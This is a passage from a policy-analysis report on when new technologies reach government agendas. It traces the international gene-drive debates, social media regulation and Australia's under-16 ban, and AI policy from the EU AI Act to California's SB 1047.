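Austin Burt, a geneticist at Imperial College London, proposed engineering such genes in 2003. He calculated that one of them could wipe out a population in fewer than 20 generations, suggested ways to limit or reverse the spread, and said people needed to discuss when eradicating a species would be acceptable. His paper drew little political attention. Biologists could not easily redirect the natural enzymes he planned to use, so the danger depended on a technique that did not yet work.

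CRISPR removed that obstacle. In July 2014 Kevin Esvelt, then at Harvard, and his colleagues described how to build a CRISPR gene drive before anyone had reported making one. In a companion article in Science, they and several policy scholars pointed out gaps in American regulation and called for public debate before any release. They wanted a much wider discussion than the one at Asilomar. Only eight months later, in March 2015, two biologists in San Diego reported the first working CRISPR drive, which they had designed independently and tested in fruit flies.

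The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in June 2016 that scientists did not know enough to support a release, but that the possible benefits justified laboratory research and highly controlled field trials. They recommended testing in stages and consulting the public throughout. Field trials are the difficult stage, because a drive that works well may spread beyond the trial site. By 2017 Esvelt regretted having suggested the basic design for conservation. He had begun work on "daisy" drives, which should stop spreading after a number of generations and so be more corrigible, in Collingridge's term.

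Gene drives came before governments through a process that the Convention on Biological Diversity had set up for new and emerging issues in general. Legal Planet's *No Restrictive Language on Gene Drives* (2018) traces this process to a 2006 decision instructing the treaty's scientific advisers to look for such issues. Synthetic biology, which covers the design and re-engineering of living things, became one of them. In 2014 the parties to the convention agreed to appoint an expert group on synthetic biology, "subject to the availability of resources". A 2015 report for the convention mentioned "potential undesired consequences" of gene drives.

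The existing channel saved time, as Kingdon's account would predict, but it had drawbacks. Nearly 200 parties have to agree by consensus, their main conference usually meets every two years, and the United States, where much of the research takes place, has never ratified the treaty.

### The moratorium that failed and the conditions that passed

Campaigners went to the December 2016 conference in Cancún, Mexico, to ask for a freeze on gene drives. The Heinrich Böll Foundation (2016), which is linked to Germany's Green party, publicised the call and reported that, the day before the conference, the German environment minister, Barbara Hendricks, had opposed any release. GMWatch (2016), which campaigns against genetic modification, described a proposed moratorium on development as well as release, because the threats were "serious and potentially irreversible".

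Governments at a UN meeting rejected calls for a moratorium on gene drives. Scientific American's *Gene Drive Moratorium Shot Down at UN Meeting* quotes Andrea Crisanti, a malaria researcher at Imperial College, as "very relieved", and reports that activists would probably try again. The agreement only urged caution, as Krisch writes in *UN Rejects Calls for Moratorium on Gene Drive Research*. Even that was worded tentatively, with the parties noting that an earlier call for precaution "can also apply to some living modified organisms containing gene drives", according to the text in *Synthetic biology* on InforMEA, a UN portal for environmental treaties.

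The dispute returned in November 2018, when the parties met in Egypt. The Royal Society (2018), Britain's national academy of sciences, argued beforehand that a moratorium would be premature. The parties' decision was more specific this time. As reproduced by InforMEA, it calls on governments to take a precautionary approach and to "only consider" introducing gene-drive organisms, even for experiments, when three conditions are met. Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, quotes these conditions. A scientifically sound risk assessment of the particular case must have been carried out, and measures to manage the risk must be in place. "Where appropriate", the free, prior and informed consent of the indigenous peoples and local communities that the release might affect must also have been sought or obtained.

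Each side found something to welcome in this text. ETC Group (2018), a campaign organisation, published a statement that the decision "puts the power back in the hands of local communities". Legal Planet, an environmental-law blog, saw no restrictive language in the text. Moloo (2018), a critic of the malaria research, thought the parties had compromised with supporters of a moratorium but doubted that the conditions were enough.

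Legal Planet's reading is closer to the wording. The parties "call upon" governments, which is not binding language, and the consent clause applies only "in accordance with national circumstances and legislation". Since consent may be "sought or obtained", a government could argue that asking was enough. But the campaigners also gained something, because before 2018 a developer could say that the convention had no particular standard for gene drives, whereas afterwards anyone planning a field trial could expect questions about all three conditions.

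The decision also leaves open whose consent counts. An ordinary field trial affects people who live near the site, but a drive that spreads from 1 per cent to 99 per cent of a population in ten generations might affect people in several countries. The text has no procedure for asking them or for what happens if some refuse.

### Assess first, or learn first?

After 2018 the argument moved from a ban to procedure. The parties had agreed that they needed regular "horizon scanning", or looking for new developments early and assessing them, but they didn't set up a process until 2022. Lim (2022), in *Biodiversity meeting agrees on limited action on technology and synthetic biology*, complained that the process covered only one cycle between conferences, with no guarantee of another. The Third World Network, the campaign organisation that published Lim's account, reports that the resulting expert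 group assessed five topics, including gene drives against disease-carrying and invasive species.

The 2024 conference in Cali, Colombia, shifted the emphasis again. Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity repeated the call for precaution but also recognised that developing countries had an unequal part in research and assessment. They ordered a plan to help countries acquire skills and technology, and parties to the convention's biosafety protocol adopted voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *CBD COP 16 Outcome statement* (2024) called the results a "turning point", but the Third World Network considered the decision on synthetic biology hollow.

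Both sides said they wanted to build "capacity" in developing countries, but they meant different kinds. In its *CBD SBSTTA 28 Position Paper on Synthetic Biology* (2026), the researchers' network asked for the ability to "research, develop and benefit from" the technologies, in preference to more assessments or horizon scanning. In *Assessment and regulatory capacity* (2026), the Third World Network asked for the same plan to focus on assessment, governance and regulation. If a country with a limited budget trained people to make gene drives before it trained people to regulate them, the regulators would depend heavily on the developers for information, much as American officials depended on Kehoe for information about lead.

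An expert group that met in 2026 could not be sure what it was assessing because it was unclear which applications count as synthetic biology, according to its report (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2026). When government delegates met in Nairobi that summer, they left the main choices open in the text they sent to the October conference. The draft, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026), shows rival wordings in square brackets. One option would create another expert group, and the alternative would declare a new group unnecessary. Delegates had not agreed whether to "remind" or "urge" governments to be cautious. They also proposed a review of all the convention's work on synthetic biology since 2010, to be submitted to the parties' nineteenth conference, which would be in about 2030 on the usual timetable.

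None of the draft's numbered proposals mentions gene drives by name. The three possible subjects for a new expert group were artificial intelligence and computational biology, uses in conservation, and methods of assessment. Gene drives could still come under the last two, but a newer technology was now competing for attention in the same venue.

The conference in Yerevan, Armenia, ended on 31 October 2026. The Convention on Biological Diversity's closing press release, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), lists synthetic biology and the risk assessment of modified organisms among the subjects of nearly 50 decisions. It doesn't describe the terms of those decisions, so it doesn't show which of the Nairobi options prevailed.

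### A close vote and a sudden halt

At a meeting in Abu Dhabi in October 2025, members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), who include governments, campaign groups and indigenous peoples' organisations, narrowly rejected a proposal for the union's own moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species. They also adopted a policy on synthetic biology that, according to IUCN (2025), neither supports nor opposes the technology. Under the policy, decisions should be made case by case, with precaution and with free, prior and informed consent. These conditions largely repeat those of 2018.

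IUCN had prepared for the vote with unusual care. Representatives of fifteen members took a training course, deliberated for a week and produced 80 recommendations, and the drafters then received more than 800 comments. Reactions were still split. GMWatch's *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025) reports that many people saw the result as a betrayal of conservation's first principles, while the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research welcomed it for allowing research to continue. IUCN says that most conservationists had been undecided, with small groups on either side. If so, the public argument may make the field look more divided than it is.

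Unlike IUCN, which cannot make law, a national government can stop a project at once. In August 2025 Target Malaria, an international research group that hopes to use gene drives against malaria mosquitoes, released genetically modified male mosquitoes in a village in Burkina Faso. These mosquitoes carried no gene drive. Their modification made most of their offspring male and was expected to fade from the population over time. National regulators had approved the release, but less than two weeks after it took place, the government ordered the project to end all its work in the country.

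Local campaigners had opposed the project for years and saw the release as a step towards gene drives, which were Target Malaria's long-term plan. The researchers replied that they had followed national law and worked with the villagers. Moloo had already criticised the project over consent in 2018. The episode shows that official approval, even after years of engagement, does not guarantee lasting political support. It also suggests that early debate can give a simpler product a controversial policy image, since the government stopped work on a mosquito that could not have spread in the way people feared.

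### Usable rules or a standing dispute?

The debate has produced rules that a careful developer could follow. The 2018 conditions, the 2024 voluntary guidance and the National Academies' staged tests set out what a project should prepare. Gene drives also come under older laws on genetically modified organisms, including the Cartagena Protocol, the biosafety treaty that took effect in 2003. A few countries have gone further. Australia, for example, has required a licence for laboratory work with working gene drives since 2019.

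Governments have been less successful at agreeing on what would count as a good enough answer. None of these texts specifies how much ecological risk is acceptable in exchange for fewer malaria deaths, and both sides can appeal to precaution. Campaigners point out that nobody can recall a gene drive after its release. Researchers reply that malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so waiting also leads to deaths. More discussion may clarify this disagreement but can't remove it, because the two sides differ about values as well as facts.

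Some of the missing facts are also hard to get without a release. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* argues that African countries need evidence to weigh the benefits against the risks. Cage experiments provide some of it. In 2018 Crisanti's group reported that a drive had wiped out caged mosquito populations within 7 to 11 generations. But a cage has no predators, seasons or neighbouring populations, so risk assessors have to estimate their effects before the first open release.

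The record does not establish that the debate prevented a reckless release. Building a drive that works reliably in wild mosquitoes has been difficult, and the projects closest to doing so wanted approval anyway. Researchers now plan field trials around consent and risk assessment, which is better evidence of the debate's influence.

### Attention without a disaster

Gene drives have had no focusing event in Birkland's sense. They have stayed on the agenda mainly because the convention's conferences are held on a schedule. At each conference, delegates ask for work that officials must report to a later one, and organisations on both sides prepare for the date. The Third World Network issued its 2026 briefing on 23 July, four days before delegates met in Nairobi. A list of papers from the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research includes one dated 16 October, three days before the Yerevan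 conference opened. These meetings are examples of the routine windows that Howlett found to be common.

Permanent organisations help as well. The *Gene Drive Research Forum*, run by the American health research foundation FNIH, brings together scientists, governments and companies between conferences. New results give them something to discuss. GeneBites describes how Tanzanian scientists built a gene-drive mosquito. *Malaria control* (2026), a SciDev.Net news explainer, raises the question of who will decide on its use as the research gets closer to Africa.

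All of this helps specialists keep the subject on the agenda, which they can do for years without public alarm, but it creates much less pressure to finish. In Jones and colleagues' friction equation, the signal has been strong enough to produce meetings and guidance but too weak to overcome the difficulty of reaching a binding agreement among nearly 200 governments.

### Mirror life

The warning about mirror bacteria came even earlier in a technology's development. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in Science that nobody should create them. The molecules in living things have a handedness, like gloves, and in a mirror bacterium they would all be reversed. Immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria recognise molecules largely by shape, so they might fail to stop it. The scientists thought building one would take at least a decade. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University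 of Minnesota, had worked towards a mirror cell but gave it up.

Over the following year scientists held international meetings, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on making mirror cells. Agreement came faster than it had for gene drives, probably because few people had a strong reason to want a mirror bacterium, whereas some people hoped gene drives would help prevent malaria. It was harder to agree on where to draw the line, since individual mirror molecules could make useful drugs and some chemists feared that broad limits would stop harmless work. Early debate seems to settle more when people give up little by forgoing a technology, although the response to mirror life was still voluntary at that stage.

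### The five dates

| | Gene drives (international) |
|---|---|
| First credible warning | 2003; July 2014 for CRISPR drives |
| Entry on the government agenda | 2015, with the first decision in December 2016 |
| First binding rule | None specific to gene drives; general rules on modified organisms apply |
| Rule in force | Has not occurred for a specific rule |
| Entrenchment | Has not occurred, because nobody has released a drive |

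The general rules come from the Cartagena Protocol, which took effect in the same year as Burt's proposal, but its drafters had crops and other ordinary modified organisms in mind.

A gene drive needs no customers or factories to become entrenched. It could become hard to remove simply because the organisms carrying it breed. The risk window has therefore been open for more than two decades, but after a release it could close before the parties next met.

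## Why did rules for social media come after mass adoption?

Facebook reached a billion monthly users in 2012, when hardly any country had a law written for social networks. Most of the important laws came between 2017 and 2025, so governments were trying to change services that billions of people already used. Debate about gene drives, by contrast, began before anyone had released one. The United States had also settled a central legal question about social media in the companies' favour before the companies existed.

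| Year | Rule | Size of the services |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Section 230 (US) shields online services from liability for users' posts | None of today's large platforms exists |
| 1998 | A US law requires parental consent before websites collect data from under-13s | The same |
| 2017 | Germany requires large platforms to remove plainly illegal posts within 24 hours | Facebook: 2 billion monthly users |
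| 2019 | Australia makes it a crime to leave certain violent videos online | Facebook: 2.4 billion; YouTube: 2 billion |
| 2022 | EU Digital Services Act | Facebook: nearly 3 billion; TikTok: over 1 billion |
| 2023 | UK Online Safety Act | Facebook: 3 billion |
| 2025 | Australia's minimum age of 16 takes effect | Facebook and Instagram: about 3 billion each |

The services were more entrenched than user numbers alone indicate. Anyone who leaves a social network loses touch with the people still on it, and by the mid-2010s newspapers, small businesses and election campaigns relied on the platforms to reach the public.

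### A law older than the platforms

In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a libel on its message boards because it moderated them. That gave companies a reason to stop moderating. Two members of Congress, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, responded with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post, and it also protects a service that removes material in good faith. Other parts of the Act imposed duties meant to keep indecent material away from children, but the Supreme Court struck them down in 1997, so companies kept their protection without those duties.

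Section 230 largely closed the courts to opponents of social media, though the courts were where opponents of tobacco had done best. Judges dismissed many suits over users' posts early, so the companies seldom had to hand over internal documents. No federal agency was responsible for platform safety either. European law protected companies less, because under a 2000 directive a hosting service could lose its protection if it knew about illegal material and left it up.

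The policy image also discouraged regulation. Many politicians and journalists saw the internet as a place of free expression, especially after protesters used Facebook and Twitter to organise during the Arab uprisings of 2011. They therefore saw rules for platforms as rules about speech, and harassment as a problem for each site's own moderators.

Worries about children had reached officials much earlier. In July 2006, when MySpace was the largest American social network, the House of Representatives voted 410–15 to make schools and libraries with certain federal funding block such sites, mainly out of fear of sexual predators. The Senate never voted on the bill. In 2008 MySpace promised 49 state attorneys general that it would make its site safer. A task force set up under that agreement found that bullying by other children was a more common danger than adult predators. Also in 2008, a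 British government review by the psychologist Tanya Byron led to a voluntary council of companies and charities. Facebook still had fewer than 100 million users when Byron reported, but American and British officials chose voluntary measures rather than binding rules.

### Three events and the laws that followed

In March 2018 the Observer and the New York Times reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. Facebook later put the figure at up to 87 million. The Guardian had described the practice in December 2015 to little effect. By 2018 the consultancy had worked on Donald Trump's winning campaign and a former employee was willing to speak publicly, so the same conduct looked like a threat to democracy.

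California passed a privacy law in June 2018, three months after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. A property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, had already drafted a privacy measure and collected enough signatures to put it to the state's voters. He agreed to withdraw it if the legislature passed a law by 28 June, and legislators met the deadline with hours to spare. They moved quickly because of that deadline, though the scandal helped by leading Facebook to stop funding the campaign against his measure in April. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, but the EU had adopted it two years earlier.

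On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. The company removed or blocked 1.5 million copies of the video within 24 hours. Australia's parliament passed a law on violent material on 4 April, 20 days after the attack. The law requires services to remove footage of terrorism, murder, torture, rape or kidnapping "expeditiously" if someone involved in the crime recorded it. A company that fails to do so can be fined up to a tenth of its annual turnover.

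Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave thousands of internal documents to the Wall Street Journal and to US officials in 2021. Some described company research linking Instagram to worse body image among some teenage girls. She testified in the Senate that October and in the European Parliament a month later.

| Event | Law | Time from the event to adoption | Was there already a draft? |
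|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, March 2018 | California Consumer Privacy Act | 3 months | Yes, as a measure for the ballot |
| Christchurch, March 2019 | Australia's law on violent material | 20 days | No public draft; similar duties existed for child abuse material |
| Haugen, autumn 2021 | California's design code for children | 11 months | Yes, a British code |
| Haugen, autumn 2021 | EU Digital Services Act | 12 months | Yes, a formal proposal from December 2020 |

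The last column mostly supports the Kingdon-based prediction that quick rules reuse old proposals. The European Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act ten months before Haugen testified, so she could have influenced its final terms but not its origin. Australia's violent-material law is a partial exception, because the government wrote it within weeks and both houses passed it within two days without prior committee review. A federal election was due by May, and few people wanted to defend the footage.

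Britain took longer than Australia because it tried to regulate much more. The government published its white paper on online harms on 8 April 2019, four days after Australia's vote, but it had been preparing the plan since 2017. The central idea, a "duty of care", came partly from Lorna Woods, a law professor, and William Perrin, a former civil servant, who had adapted it from laws such as the 1974 act on safety at work. Ministers then spent years arguing over which services and harms to cover, and dropped a proposed duty on material that was legal but harmful to adults. The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, under the fourth prime minister since the white paper. Ofcom, the communications regulator, had to write detailed codes before companies could comply, so the duties on illegal material applied only from March 2025 and those protecting children from July 2025.

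The Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services must assess the risks they create, including risks to children, and let outside auditors check their work. By design, these duties reach a platform only after it has become popular. That spares small firms, but it also means the strictest safeguards don't apply when a service would be easiest to change. The Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, in December 2025.

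### How the issue became child safety

In the United States, many Republicans accused platforms of removing too much content, while many Democrats accused them of removing too little, but both parties could agree on protecting children. The Kids Online Safety Act, which senators from both parties introduced four months after Haugen's testimony, would have given platforms a duty of care towards minors. It passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024. The House did not vote on it before that Congress ended, partly because opponents feared officials would use the duty to suppress lawful speech.

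A law about ownership moved much faster. In 2024, a bill requiring TikTok's Chinese parent to sell the app or face a ban became law 50 days after it was introduced in Congress. Its policy image was national security. In 2025, Congress also passed a narrow law requiring platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent.

The 2006 vote shows that concern for children was not enough alone. By the 2020s campaigners also had internal company documents, and bereaved parents were telling legislators about children who had died by suicide or bought drugs online. In 2024 the American social psychologist Jonathan Haidt published *The Anxious Generation*, which blamed smartphones and social media for a rise in teenage mental illness and proposed a minimum age of 16. Perrino (2026), in *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals*, notes how widely that proposal spread.

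Lawyers, meanwhile, found a way around Section 230. They argued that features such as endless scrolling and autoplay were defective designs, which made the companies liable for their own choices rather than for users' posts. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used their services since childhood. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety. There are thousands of similar claims, and repeated losses could push companies to redesign their products without a new statute. States have also continued to pass laws. *Countries move to ban social media for children* (Ayobami, 2026) reports that California's governor signed about a dozen child-safety laws in September 2026, including one that bars platforms from offering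 addictive features to under-16s from early 2027.

### Australia's minimum age

Australia's national law began in a state government. Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, says his wife read Haidt's book and told him to do something about it. He asked a former chief justice, Robert French, to examine the options, and in September 2024 French delivered a report with a draft bill. The federal government took up the idea and introduced its own bill on 21 November. A Senate committee allowed about a day for submissions and received around 15,000. Parliament passed the law on 29 November, less than three months after French's report and within months of a federal election.

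*Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026), a medical journal article, cites a study that Australia's government commissioned. The study found that 96 per cent of children aged 10 to 15 used social media, about 70 per cent of these had seen harmful content, and about 14 per cent had experienced grooming behaviour. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required ten services, including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube, to take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s holding accounts. Children can still watch public videos without an account, and the law doesn't punish those who keep their accounts.

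Platforms removed, deactivated or restricted 4.7 million accounts under Australia's social media ban, according to an early total from the regulator cited by Social Media Today. The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026) reports that Meta alone removed 1,536,000 in the first year. But Australia has about two million children aged 10 to 15, so many of the 4.7 million accounts must have been duplicates or little used.

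The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, is surveying more than 4,000 children and their parents over time, which gives a better idea of what changed. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* reports that the share of 10- to 15-year-olds with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52 to 42 per cent after three months, but the share using one in any way fell only from 86 to 81 per cent. About half of the children who kept accounts said the platform had not checked their age. One in three parents of young users did not know their child was using a restricted platform, up from one in four. Gaming and messaging increased, while sleep, sport and time with friends barely changed.

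*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 408 adolescents before and after the law took effect. It compared those just under 16 with those just over it, because a sudden difference at that age would probably be due to the law. It found no clear difference, but its sample size was chosen to detect a 45-point gap in daily use, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 per cent among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80 to 89 per cent among those over 16. This hints at an effect, though the groups were small and older teenagers may have been changing their habits anyway.

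Teenagers' friends may be a bigger obstacle to a social media ban than technology. *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) found that about 25 per cent of 14- and 15-year-olds were obeying the ban after four months, and only about 5 per cent two months later. Teenagers said they would stay off social media only if two out of three of their peers did. If everyone has that threshold, compliance will fall if it starts at 25 per cent but hold if it starts at 70 per cent. A partly enforced ban could therefore achieve very little, even though nearly all teenagers might accept a well-enforced one. The same law would have faced a much smaller coordination problem in 2008, when fewer children would have lost contact with friends by leaving.

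The Australian government responded by strengthening enforcement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*, describes a June bill that would let the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails. By October the maximum fine had doubled to A$109.2 million, and the communications minister expected court action against five platforms, according to 凤凰网's *违反未成年社交媒体禁令，澳大利亚将起诉脸书等五大平台* (2026), a Chinese report of a Bloomberg interview. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) reports that in November the High Court heard arguments from Reddit and a rights group that the ban interferes with political communication.

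Other governments began to follow before any of these results were available. Perrino counts more than 60 countries formally exploring restrictions by October 2026, but only seven with bans in operation. Brazil links under-16s' accounts to their parents', and Malaysia postponed its ban from June 2026 to January 2027 after companies declined to comply. Britain announced plans in June to ban under-16s (ABC News, *The UK is banning children's social media use*, 2026), less than a year after its existing child-safety duties took effect. The European Commission proposed a ban for under-13s in September, with limited access until 15. Estonia, Mexico and South Africa have rejected or opposed full bans.

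Borrowing from other governments seems to have sped up acceptance of social media rules, but those that followed Australia mostly had evidence that such a law could pass, and little evidence yet that it would work.

### Does social media harm teenagers' mental health?

Whether these laws came late depends partly on what social media does to children. Haidt points out that depression and self-harm rose among teenagers, especially girls, in several countries in the early 2010s, just as smartphones and Instagram spread. He argues that social media harms children partly by changing how their peers socialize. If a whole class moves its social life online, a girl who stays off is isolated, so comparing users with non-users will understate the harm.

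Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, answered Jonathan Haidt in a 2024 review in Nature. She wrote that researchers had looked for large effects and mostly found small or mixed ones, and that teenagers' existing troubles may lead them to use social media more. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski had reached a similar view in 2019. Using surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents, they found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being. Haidt and his colleague Jean Twenge objected that the analysis combined social media with television and gaming, and girls with boys.

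More recent Australian data also show small associations. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, surveyed 365 children just before the ban. Age at first use of social media explained about 5 per cent of the variation in anxiety, and having an account explained less than 2 per cent. A single survey cannot show whether social media use or anxiety came first, and families that allow early use may differ in other ways.

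Social media use could explain a small percentage of the variation in teenage depression and still cause many cases. Suppose half of all teenagers are heavy users, and 13 per cent of heavy users are depressed, compared with 10 per cent of light users. Heavy use then explains only about 0.2 per cent of the variation in who is depressed. But if heavy use causes the difference, it produces 15,000 extra cases per million teenagers. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether heavy use causes depression.

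Experiments and natural experiments help show whether social media harms mental health, though mostly for adults. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared American colleges that Facebook reached at different times between 2004 and 2006, and found that students' mental health worsened after it arrived. This is among the better evidence for a causal effect, but college students using a campus website in 2005 differ greatly from 13-year-olds using TikTok. *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media* (Lim, Cheng and Lim, 2026) concludes that the evidence does not support a simple screen-time model, and that risk depends more on the child's vulnerability and the type of content.

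If Haidt is right, governments waited more than a decade while a generation came to harm. But an age limit introduced in 2012 might have done little for mental health if Odgers and Przybylski are right, in which case its absence was no great failure. Nobody seriously doubts other harms, such as adults grooming children through these services or a killer broadcasting a massacre on one. The response to those harms was late whoever is right about mental health, although an age limit is only one possible remedy.

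### The five dates

| | General safety duties (Britain) | Minimum age of 16 (Australia) |
|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | 2008 | 2017, still disputed |
| Entry on the government agenda | 2008 for voluntary measures; 2017 for a law | 2024 |
| First binding rule | October 2023 | November 2024 |
| Rule in force | March 2025; July 2025 for the main child-safety duties | December 2025 |
| Entrenchment | About 2012 | About 2012 |

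The table dates the British warning from Byron's review. For the minimum age, it uses the year Twenge brought the case against smartphones to a wide public, though a sceptic could leave that cell blank. Britain had about four years after Byron's warning before the platforms became entrenched, but it took seventeen to bring its general duties into force. Australia needed less than two years to bring in a minimum age once its national government took up the idea, but by then the platforms had been entrenched for over a decade.

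## How has the AI policy agenda formed since 2022?

AI reached governments' policy agendas earlier in its spread than social media had. The European Union already had a draft law when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and summits, safety institutes and state laws followed within two years. Political interest in AI safety fell sharply in 2025 and revived in 2026, after a new model proved able to find security flaws on a large scale. By December 2026 the EU had imposed binding duties on developers of the most capable models, while the US Congress was still considering three proposals.

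### What officials noticed before ChatGPT

American officials were writing about AI long before most voters had used it. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, recorded the events mentioned in 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the federal government had listed as its key AI strategy papers. Across about 2,300 pages, forty documents cited at least one event he called traditional, such as a technical advance, a computer's victory at a game or a military development abroad. Only ten cited a scandal, disaster or protest. Traditional events made up nearly 96 per cent of the events cited, although wrongful arrests and self-driving car crashes had been well publicised.

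Ethics came up in 57 of the documents, almost as many as the 59 that discussed innovation, but often without a specific remedy. Schiff did all the coding himself, and his definition of a focusing event is much looser than Thomas Birkland's. Most of the documents came from the executive branch, so Congress may have had other concerns. Still, the results suggest that AI reached the federal agenda mainly through economic rivalry and demonstrations of its abilities, and hardly at all through accidents.

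A second study, *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024), examined whether politicians follow the public by comparing 4.9 million #AI tweets from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress. Together, members normally posted about 6.7 such tweets a week. A rise of one standard deviation in the public's tweets was associated with about 1.5 more from Congress, an increase of 22 per cent. The increase in the other direction was only about 2 per cent.

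The increase was 20 per cent for tweets about innovation and 13 per cent for tweets about ethics. Only the first was statistically significant, but the two estimates are imprecise and fairly close, so the study cannot show that Congress responded more to economics than to ethics. Signé's review infers from the lack of significance that public discussion of ethics had no influence, which is a firmer claim than the results support. Schiff also warns that the same outside events could have prompted both groups to post. People who use the hashtag #AI are probably more enthusiastic about technology than the average voter.

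Legislators seem willing to hear about ethics when someone approaches them directly. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* describes a field experiment in which researchers and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each email contained a story, expert information or, for comparison, background about the think tank. It also stressed either technological competition or ethics. The researchers measured engagement by counting link clicks and webinar registrations. Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories raised it by 34 per cent. Emails about ethics did as well as those about technological competition, and offices in states with less experience of AI policy were more responsive. Clicking a link doesn't commit a legislator to anything, but the result suggests that policy entrepreneurs could get legislators' attention on a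 subject that few of them knew well.

In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched the opinion pages of Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 318 articles that mentioned AI, of which 74 were actually about AI. Three readers divided the 74 among themselves and classified 11 as mainly about long-term or hypothetical dangers, 31 as about present dangers such as biased software, and 32 as not about risk. Articles became much more frequent after ChatGPT's release, especially those about present dangers.

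Academics wrote 31 of the Swedish articles and politicians 14, and no politician wrote about long-term risk. One mathematician wrote four of the articles on long-term risk. Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that academics led the debate. This fairly describes the opinion pages, but politicians have other ways to set an agenda, and Swedish officials were negotiating an AI law in Brussels at the time. The published breakdown of risk by author type contains small errors, with columns that do not add up to their totals.

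### What ChatGPT changed

ChatGPT was a capability demonstration that, by one estimate, reached 100 million users within two months. Officials learned of it at about the same time as everyone else and could try it themselves.

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. The draft classified AI systems by their use, banning a few, such as social scoring by governments, and placing strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. A chatbot that can write a poem, a job reference or a computer program did not fit this scheme well. National governments began discussing general-purpose systems in late 2021, and on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, they adopted a position that left the details for later. The subject was therefore already on Europe's agenda when ChatGPT was released, but ChatGPT made it much harder to postpone. *Toward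 a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the EU "scrambled to modify its AI Act".

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to impose duties on developers of large general-purpose models. In November France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules, partly to protect young European companies. Under the compromise reached in December, developers of all general-purpose models must document them. Those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations.

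A fixed number like this can go out of date quickly. Suppose better methods cut the calculations needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. After two years, a developer could match a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> calculations using one-ninth as many, about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and fall well below the threshold. The negotiators let the Commission change the threshold without a new law, much as the parties to the Montreal Protocol can adjust the size of their cuts.

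China's government acted faster, issuing rules for public generative AI services in July 2023 that took effect that August. The rules are largely concerned with controlling the content those services produce. This fits Herweg and colleagues' expectation that an autocracy will move quickly when a problem threatens its hold on power.

In October 2023, US President Joe Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs and safety tests. This was another quick rule that drew on an older law, the Defense Production Act of 1950. Britain held the first AI Safety Summit the following month, where 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each founded an institute to test such models. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish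 safety plans.

The number of state AI laws rose from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024, according to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026). In *Making AI policy*, Grossmann (2025) interviewed Chinnu Parinandi, a political scientist who had studied 181 state AI bills from before ChatGPT's effects. States were less likely to adopt these bills when unemployment or inflation rose, and more likely to when Democrats controlled the whole state government. Parinandi thought legislators were treating AI as "a fairly normal policy problem".

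California's SB 1047, the most ambitious state bill of that period, would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Leicht (2024) argues in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that safety campaigners attempted too much in the policy window that ChatGPT opened. They asked companies to accept immediate costs to prevent harms that had not yet appeared. Their vivid warnings about AI and biological weapons damaged their credibility when early tests found limited danger, and their opponents learned to organise. He thinks they should have concentrated on the safety institutes, which drew little opposition and could advise governments when the next window opened.

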